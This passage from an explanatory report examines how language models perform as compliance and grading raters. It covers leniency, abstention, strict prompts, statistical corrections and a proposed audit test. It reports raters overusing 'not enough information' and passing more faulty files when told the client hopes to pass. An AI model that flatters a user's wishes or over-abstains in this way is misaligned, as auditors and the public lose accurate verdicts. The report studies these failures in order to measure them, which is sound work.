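A "no" in the last column means that the model accepts the description, so it should be compared with the first column of figures. Braun instead compared it with how often the models had originally chosen the *other* option, which made "no" look more common for four of the five models. All five answered "yes" to "Do you disagree?" more than half the time. The models accepted the description less often whenever they had to agree or disagree with it, but they had no general preference for the word "no".

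If this carries over to compliance, "Does the system comply?" would produce fewer passes than "Is the system compliant or non-compliant?". Fewer passes wouldn't necessarily mean better ratings. With the yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rightly rejected 48% more texts, but it also wrongly rejected 29% more. Part of the difference may come from the two-option wording, which always named the description first and may have made GPT-4o more likely to choose it.

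The pattern didn't hold in other languages. On German contract clauses, GPT-4o accepted the description 17% of the time when offered both options and 37% of the time when asked a yes-or-no question. So a bank in Vienna couldn't rely on an English test of its prompt.

### Splitting a judgement into a checklist

A prompt can use many small questions in place of one broad compliance rating. For the lender's logs, the questions might be whether they record failed logins, whether each entry has a time, and whether the lender keeps the logs for twelve months. This seems promising because GPT-4o extracted single facts from Polish procurement cases very well but marked whole judgments very badly.

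A comparison from the research organisation RAND gives less reason for optimism. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five grading methods against expert scores:

- a single rubric, with one prompt that describes the task and each possible score
- a list of items, with a separate yes-or-no question for each, whose answers add up to the score
- weighted criteria, in which a model breaks the rubric into smaller parts that count for different amounts
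- a rubric that a model has rewritten in more detail
- a prompt that a program has optimised on artificial examples

The models graded school essays, chatbot responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and logs of AI agents ordering DNA. The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the scale, for the single rubric and the two methods that split the judgement.

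| Model | Essays: single rubric / criteria | Harmful requests: single rubric / criteria | Biology: single rubric / item list | DNA orders: single rubric / item list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
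| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

Weighted criteria did worse in every case, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4.1 on essays. The item list helped the three smaller models on the biology questions, where an answer could have up to 22 required points. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track so many points in one prompt. Most of those differences could be due to chance, since there were only 48 biology answers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. The rewritten rubrics and optimised prompts helped slightly at best and sometimes made the errors several times larger.

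The weights for the criteria came from artificial examples and may have been bad, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the rating. The models are also old, and the figures don't include the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether a checklist makes a rater more or less lenient. They do show that a more detailed report can be less accurate. Readers would probably trust nine small scores, each with an explanation, more than a single number, but on the harmful requests the single number was much closer to the experts' judgement.

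A compliance checklist also needs a rule for combining the answers, such as "fail if any mandatory item is missing". If the law requires the lender's logs to record times, include failed logins and be kept for twelve months, leaving out failed logins puts the lender in breach. A total that counts every item equally would still give it two thirds of the marks. Ordinary software can apply the combining rule more reliably than the model can.

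### Whether models use "not enough evidence" correctly

A "not enough evidence" option only helps if the rater chooses it at the right times. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 public claims. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". For each claim, they received the evidence that fact-checkers had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. In a second test, they received only the unrelated passages.

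| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims judged correctly, of 105 | 72 | 44 |
| Refuted claims judged correctly, of 105 | 74 | 73 |
| Claims without enough information judged correctly, of 45 | 33 | 38 |
| Claims with conflicting evidence judged correctly, of 45 | 7 | 1 |
| Total "not enough information" answers, of 300 | 93 | 151 |
| Claims decided after removal of the evidence, of 300 | 43 | 21 |

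Both models used the option too often. The larger one used it more than three times as often as it should have, including on 59 of the 105 supported claims. It still recognised false claims as well as the smaller model did, so the overuse reduced its accuracy almost entirely on true claims. In an audit, this would look like a low acceptance rate with an unchanged violation detection rate.

Whether that caution is a fault depends on the standard of proof. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the eight-month sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim and mentioned that the names were missing, while the larger one answered "not enough information". The fact-checkers had accepted the claim, but an auditor checking whether a certificate belongs to this lender or to another company would want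 the stricter reading. The prompt had also asked for evidence of the whole claim, and Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the smaller model, so a different prompt might have reduced the difference between the models.

Both models also decided some claims without the evidence. Most of these verdicts were right (27 of 43 for the smaller model and 17 of 21 for the larger), perhaps because the models remembered the facts or a leftover passage happened to be relevant. If a compliance rater does this, nobody can trace its rating to the file, even if the rating is right.

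Other research has mostly found that models answer when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on questions that have no answer. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), such models can recognise that a question is unanswerable and still answer it, though a two-stage method made them abstain much more often without harming their reasoning. A compliance rater might answer too often or too rarely, so an organisation has to test it both on complete files and on copies with the decisive page removed. Testing only on incomplete files isn't enough, because a rater that always answers "not enough evidence" would get every one of them right.

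In the test with claims, the two models between them recognised only 8 of 90 cases with mixed evidence. "Partly compliant" is a different judgement, but it also requires a rater to weigh good and bad evidence together, so it needs its own test cases.

### Strict output formats

Software that collects ratings usually needs them in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it while the model writes, by blocking any output that would break it. Enforcing the format guarantees that the rating is one of the permitted words, but it may make the model's reasoning worse.

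Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. Asking for a format lowered the six open models' average accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 1 to 7 percentage points, and enforcing it usually lowered accuracy slightly more. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the format was only requested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most of the loss came from enforcing the format. In three open models, asking for JSON had little effect, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B to 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The disagreement suggests that the effect depends on the model and the software, so the effects of requesting and enforcing a format are both worth measuring.

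Task difficulty also matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a long JSON template that required the model to fill in its reasoning step by step. The template made little difference on easy maths problems. On hard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because it hit its length limit. Haiku got 82% when it could reason freely before filling in the template. GPT-4o mini did worst, dropping from 60% to 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call and in practice wrote no reasoning beforehand.

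None of these tests involved compliance, and a wrong answer in maths is neither lenient nor strict. Still, checking a long file against a legal article is hard for many models, and putting a short rating field after a free-form analysis has almost no downside. A correctly formatted "compliant" shows only that the software can read the answer, because the model may still have guessed.

### Leaving doubtful cases out of the total

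A report that has a category for doubtful cases also needs a rule for counting them. *ContextLens* (2026), a system that checks privacy and safety cases against the law, treats a case as prohibited if it can't confirm a legal basis for permitting it. Its designers consider a wrongly permitted violation much worse than a false alarm, and they want a person to review these default verdicts. They also recalculated the system's accuracy without these cases. With one small model, this excluded 22 cases and raised accuracy from 85.19% to 85.64%.

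The designers take this as a sign that uncertainty harms compliance assessment, but the model gave the same answers in both calculations. Removing the cases that are hardest for a model usually raises its accuracy, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a better rater.

The same choice can make a company look better. In the invented example, the company meets 50 of 100 requirements, but if the report leaves out the 20 undocumented ones, it meets 50 of 80, or 62.5%. Counting each partly met requirement as half raises that to 75%. The company could also raise the share fully met from 62.5% to 71% (50 of 70) by deleting the documents that reveal its 10 breaches, because those requirements would then become "not enough evidence" too. A report removes that incentive if it always calculates the share from all 100 requirements and lists the undocumented ones by name.

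## Measuring and correcting the bias that remains

A rater can still pass too many cases even when it has the right documents, writes an analysis before rating and chooses from sensible categories. An organisation can then try to change how the rater judges, or it can measure the errors and correct the reported result. Correcting the result requires cases that people have already labelled, and it may fix a company's total without showing which violations the rater missed.

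### Telling the model to be strict

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Marino and colleagues gave GPT-4o three versions of the AI Act test that differed only in tone. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, show the total points by which GPT-4o's 120 scores were too high or too low.

| Instruction | Signed error | Average size of error | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Points too high | Points too low |
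|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.492 | 0.575 | 0.759 | 64 | 5 |
| "Rigorous but fair" | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.775 | 61 | 6 |
| "Harsh but fair" | +0.125 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 46 | 31 |

Asking for rigour made little difference. Asking for harshness cut the signed error by almost three quarters, but mostly by adding new mistakes. Of the 40-point drop, 15 points came from fewer excessive scores and 25 from scores that were now too low. The same thing happened when GPT-5 mini rated applicants in groups of five on the fifths scale.

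GPT-4o also became slightly worse at telling good excerpts from bad ones, as its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.842 to 0.791. The correlation would not have changed if harshness had lowered every score equally, because the excerpts would have stayed in the same order. Scores that hit the bottom of the scale could explain part of the drop.

A harsh prompt can lower a rater's scores without helping it find violations. Suppose one lender logs failed logins, another doesn't, and the rater gives both a 4. If a harsh prompt lowers both scores to 3, both lenders fail, even though the first complied and the rater still hasn't detected the second's missing logs. A rater that had detected the violation would give the second lender a 2 and leave the first at 4.

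*Youden's J* measures how well a rater distinguishes compliance from violations. It equals the acceptance rate plus the violation detection rate, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A harsh prompt that raises detection by 20 percentage points and lowers acceptance by 20 leaves J unchanged.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives a lower limit on how many requirements an overly strict rater wrongly rejects. If a company meets 60 of 100 requirements and the rater passes only 45, the rater must have wrongly rejected at least 15, regardless of its legal knowledge. The paper also reports a test in which judges were made stricter by raising the confidence required to accept an answer. Three judges needed cut-offs between 0.97 and 0.998 to bring acceptance down to 35%. At those cut-offs, most of the rejected answers were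 ones the judge had rated as probably correct.

A numerical cut-off offers control that a prompt doesn't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking the model for a graded score and choosing the cut-off separately, by the same rule for every model. It also proves that, of two judges, the one with the higher detection rate at its default setting can be the worse one when their cut-offs are comparable.

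The exact word matters as well. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), models marked computer science exams under five instructions. These are the errors of two of them, in marks:

| Instruction | GLM-4 32B: signed error | GLM-4 32B: average size | Gemma 3 27B: signed error | Gemma 3 27B: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.50 | 2.85 | −1.52 | 4.32 |
| "Lenient" | +5.00 | 5.33 | +2.29 | 4.55 |
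| "Rigorous" | +0.03 | 2.74 | −3.49 | 4.88 |
| "Exacting" | −2.34 | 3.72 | −4.03 | 5.47 |
| "Strict" | −9.43 | 9.66 | −11.50 | 11.55 |

"Rigorous" and "strict" mean nearly the same thing to a person, but GLM's marks differed by more than nine points depending on which word the prompt used. Gemma already marked too harshly with the neutral prompt, so copying a strict instruction from another model's prompt would have made its bias much worse.

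Detailed instructions may be a gentler way to reduce leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the models' errors were wrong acceptances. With a long prompt that contained classification rules, a reasoning procedure and examples, the share fell to 52.4%. Accuracy hardly changed from its average of 96.5%, so the long prompt mainly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. At that accuracy, a model would make about 21 errors with either prompt, but its wrong acceptances would fall from about 17 to 11 and its wrong rejections would rise from about 4 to 10.

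That would still be a good trade for most auditors, since a person usually reviews the rejections. However, where at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt agreed, the study used their consensus as the right answer. If nearly all of them wrongly accepted an answer, the study counted that acceptance as correct, so the test can't detect leniency that the models share.

### Solving for the true compliance rate

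An organisation can also leave the rater as it is and correct the total. If experts have labelled enough cases to estimate the acceptance rate *a* and the violation detection rate *d*, the earlier equation for the reported rate *P* gives the true rate *g*:

g = (P + d − 1) / (a + d − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a margin of error.

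For the invented company that the rater reported as 87.6% compliant, with a = 0.96 and d = 0.25, the calculation is:

g = (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

This recovers the true 60%. But suppose the auditor estimated *d* from only 20 labelled violations, and the rater happened to catch seven of them instead of five. The auditor would then use 0.35 for *d*, and the formula would give 0.226 / 0.31, or 73%, which is 13 points too high.

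The correction divides by J, which is only 0.21 for this rater, so any error in the reported rate becomes almost five times as large. With 100 labelled violations, 100 labelled compliant cases and 100 requirements to rate, the formula from Lee and colleagues puts the company's true rate between roughly 20% and 95%. A better rater, with a = 0.95 and d = 0.90, would need less correction and would narrow that range to between 48% and 72% with the same amount of labelling.

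Choosing which cases to label can help a little. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten violations and ten compliant cases, then concentrating on the type that contributes more uncertainty. For this lenient rater and this company, that means about three violations for every two compliant cases.

The correction can raise a result as well as lower it. A rater with a = 0.9 and d = 0.7 misses three violations in ten, but it overrates only companies that meet less than 75% of their requirements. It underrates those that meet more, so the correction could raise their results.

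### When error rates differ between companies

Measuring *a* and *d* once and using them for every company can make comparisons between companies less accurate, though it saves a lot of work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested an equivalent shortcut on two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

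The judge's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and only 0.094 on Gemma's answers to the same questions, so its error rates on one model's answers were a poor guide to its error rates on the other's. J could easily differ as much between two companies with different lawyers, systems and writing styles.

Researchers often have to make this assumption anyway. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. Its labelled cases included no pairs from two human reviewers, so it had to assume that the error rates carry over to those pairs, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested".

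A safer method, called PPI++, starts from experts' ratings of the company in question:

estimate = experts' rate on a sample + λ × (rater's rate on everything − rater's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the rater is. If the rater is poor, λ is close to zero and the result is what the experts found in their sample. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, although by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The drawback is the cost, because every company needs its own expert sample.

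### Voting, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several methods of getting accurate totals from the fourteen models that had checked comments on students' code. They used each method to estimate the share of valid comments from each of the six models whose comments people had labelled, and judged the method by its largest error.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
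| Worst single rater | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable outputs | 4.8 |
| Invalid if at least 4 of 14 raters object, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression with one labelled set | about the same as the veto |
| Regression with five labelled sets | 1.2 |

The drop from 14.8 to 4.8 came from how the ratings were processed, not from the raters' judgement. About 9.7% of the ratings were unusable, for example because a rater had misquoted the comment or returned the wrong field. The researchers standardised the labels and matched comments that were almost identical, which reduced the unusable share to 3.5%. A compliance team should likewise report how many ratings its software couldn't read, and should never count a missing rating as a pass or a fail without saying so.

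The veto suits lenient raters because their objections are rarer than their approvals and so carry more information. It raised the violation detection rate to 30.9%, from 19.2% with a majority vote, and kept the acceptance rate at 95.5%. But it still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments, including those that none of the fourteen models had caught.

The veto estimated the total well because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Applied to all 5,973 labelled comments, those rates mean that it passed about 313 invalid comments and rejected about 248 valid ones. The errors would not cancel out for the company that meets 60% of its requirements. The veto would report 85%, hardly better than the 87.6% from the single lenient rater. The low error of 2.8 points therefore depends on invalid items being rare. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to find that four was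 the best number of objections.

Their regression applies the equation for the reported rate to every pairing of rater and model. Fourteen raters judged comments from fourteen models, which gives 196 reported rates. From these, a program estimates 42 unknowns: the true share of valid comments from each model, and the acceptance and detection rates of each rater. It adjusts the estimates until they reproduce the reported rates while staying close to the values known from labelled data. Without any labelled data it did badly, with errors of up to 15.8 points, because it could not distinguish the raters' shared leniency from a higher share of valid comments.

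The regression, too, assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every party it judges. This assumption held well enough here, perhaps because all the models commented on the same 366 programs. The labelling is also slow. Adding five labelled sets to an existing one took an estimated 200 hours.

The regression corrects only the total. A regulator could use it to estimate how common violations are among 500 companies. But it wouldn't tell a lender how to fix its logs, because a corrected compliance rate of 60% doesn't show which requirements the lender breaches.

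Fewer raters may be enough for scores on a scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different models' ratings of how positive or toxic a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% to 37%, but averaging can't remove a bias that all three models share.

### Separating the rater's lean from everything else

A signed error against a panel of experts can reflect a lenient rater, but also a strict expert or a few odd documents. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have proposed a way to separate these influences. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each rating as the visible result of a continuous hidden score, with cut-off points that divide it into 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the simplest version:

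hidden score = average + b × rater

Here "rater" is +1 for the model and −1 for the human, so the difference between them is 2b. The hidden scale is in log-odds, so if the human would give a document a 4 or 5 half the time, a model that is 1 unit more lenient would do so 73% of the time.

The auditor can then add a term for each further question:

| Question | Term to add |
|---|---|
| Is one rater more lenient than the others? | A separate effect for each rater, human or model |
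| Do some documents get high ratings from everyone? | An effect for each document |
| Does a rater favour one company? | An interaction between rater and company |
| Do longer documents get higher ratings? | The document's length |

In the AI Act test, for example, the very strict expert and the lenient one would each get their own effect, so their ratings could be kept without distorting the comparison.

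The framework is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values with their probabilities instead of a single estimate. This is useful with small samples, and few organisations can afford hundreds of expert ratings. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also works for pass-or-fail ratings and counts of mistakes, and that the software is free.

Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. Their usual range is 0.18 either way on the hidden scale. A shift of 0.18 upward would raise a 50% chance of a high rating to about 54.5%. An auditor who rates thousands of companies might want a narrower range, because a bias of that size could result in dozens of borderline files passing.

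The paper's worked examples all use simulated data, so they show how to apply the framework but not how well it would work on compliance files. Like any comparison with human ratings, the framework also can't show whether the model or the people are right.

### Turning the rule into code

Another remedy is to not let the language model make the final decision. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Korean agency that outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but didn't publish the details until 20 October 2021. A model judged the agency compliant because the details were public. But Korean law requires people to be able to check such details at any time, and for about 16 months they couldn't.

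Their system, Code-as-Auditor, handles such a case in four steps:

1. GPT-5 translates each provision of the law into a short program that states when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and how it affects other provisions. A second prompt scores the program and requests improvements, for up to ten rounds.
2. For each case, the system splits every condition into questions about who, what, when and where. "Did the agency disclose the details?" leads to "Did it disclose them in June 2020?"
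3. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each question as true, false or absent from the evidence.
4. The program combines the answers into a verdict.

The researchers compared this with asking the small model directly. The share of flags that were correct can be calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Law | Violations found: direct / Code-as-Auditor | Flags that were right: direct / Code-as-Auditor | F1: direct / Code-as-Auditor |
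|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0% / 84.5% | 30% / 98% | 46.0 / 90.7 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72.8% / 74.7% | 31% / 52% | 43.5 / 61.2 |
| Korea's privacy law | 87.5% / 80.0% | 18% / 42% | 29.4 / 55.3 |

The F1 scores improved a great deal and beat the best other method by 3.1 to 12.3 points, but the gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Under two of the three laws, Code-as-Auditor found fewer violations than the direct prompt. The small model had been far too strict, and the system made it more accurate partly by making it less strict. The facial-image case shows how code can catch a lenient mistake, but these results don't show that it does so more often.

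The system's advantage over stronger models was also small. On a test about US telemarketing rules, it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5. On US tax law, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 mini.

Without splitting the conditions by who, what, when and where, the share of violations found under the Korean law fell by almost 38 percentage points.

When the evidence doesn't answer a question, Code-as-Auditor leans against finding a violation, as a court would if nobody had proved the point. An auditor would have to change this default because it benefits companies that leave things out. The system lists the unanswered questions, so an auditor could keep those requirements open and ask for the missing documents. The code may also misstate the law, since the scoring step can confirm that the code is well formed but not that it preserves the law's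 meaning. A lawyer should read the code before it is used, because the system reuses it for every case and one mistranslated exception would affect every company the exception applies to.

### A test an auditor could run

An organisation can measure its own rater's leniency and sycophancy with a few dozen files. It can start with 40 real or realistic files that comply, with the company names removed. Someone who knows the law then makes two more versions of each, one with a fault added to the text and one with a passage that proves compliance removed. This gives 120 files, as many as in the AI Act test.

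The planted violations have to be subtle, or even a lenient rater will catch them. Marino and colleagues found that short prompts produced violations that were "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic". In their final prompt, they asked for the exact words of the law, a concrete standard that experts would apply, the breach, and the reason the breach was realistic but easy to miss. For the lender, the breach might be a log that records failed logins from the website but not from the mobile app.

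Three experts then rate each file without knowing which version it is or how the rater or the other experts rated it. No expert should see two versions of the same file, because comparing them would reveal the violation. If none of the experts considers a planted fault a breach, it is a bad test item. Comparing the rater's scores with the experts' also gives the signed error at each level of the scale.

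The rater gets each file with three prompts that are identical except for one sentence. The neutral prompt states no wish, the second says the client hopes to pass, and the third says the person asking suspects a breach. Each prompt needs several runs, because some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this kind of baseline to test models that judge whether AI agents behaved safely. They ran the same prompt three times to measure how many verdicts changed without rewording, then subtracted that share from the share that changed after rewording. Rewriting the policy without altering its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71%, nearly all in the expected direction.

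Weng and colleagues varied the policy rather than the user's wishes, but the same subtraction works for both. It also requires the text of the rule to stay the same throughout the test, including the order of its exceptions.

These are invented results for one rater:

| Prompt | Compliant files passed, of 40 | Files with a fault rejected, of 40 | Files with a missing passage rejected or left open, of 40 |
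|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37 | 18 | 34 |
| Neutral, second run | 36 | 19 | 33 |
| Client hopes to pass | 39 | 11 | 31 |
| User suspects a breach | 30 | 23 | 38 |

With the neutral prompt, this rater flags most gaps but misses more than half of the faults, so it is fairly reliable about what a file omits but lenient about what the file says. With a hopeful client, it catches 11 faults instead of 18, a change far larger than the one between two identical runs. The auditor should also count the changes file by file, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

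The last row does not justify telling the rater that every client is under suspicion. The rater then catches five more faults but also rejects seven more compliant files. For these two groups, J falls from 0.375 to 0.325, so the rater becomes harsher without getting better at telling good files from bad.

Forty faults are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If the model detects 45% of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. If the auditor uses the results to improve the prompt, they need to test the new version on files that played no part in the changes. A new model also needs a new test, even if it comes from the same developer.

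Planted violations may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so an expert should also read a random sample of the requirements that the rater passed in each real audit. For the company with 87.6% reported compliance, about a third of the passes are wrong, so a sample of 20 would include about seven wrong passes. If all 20 were right, up to about 14% of the company's passes could still be wrong.
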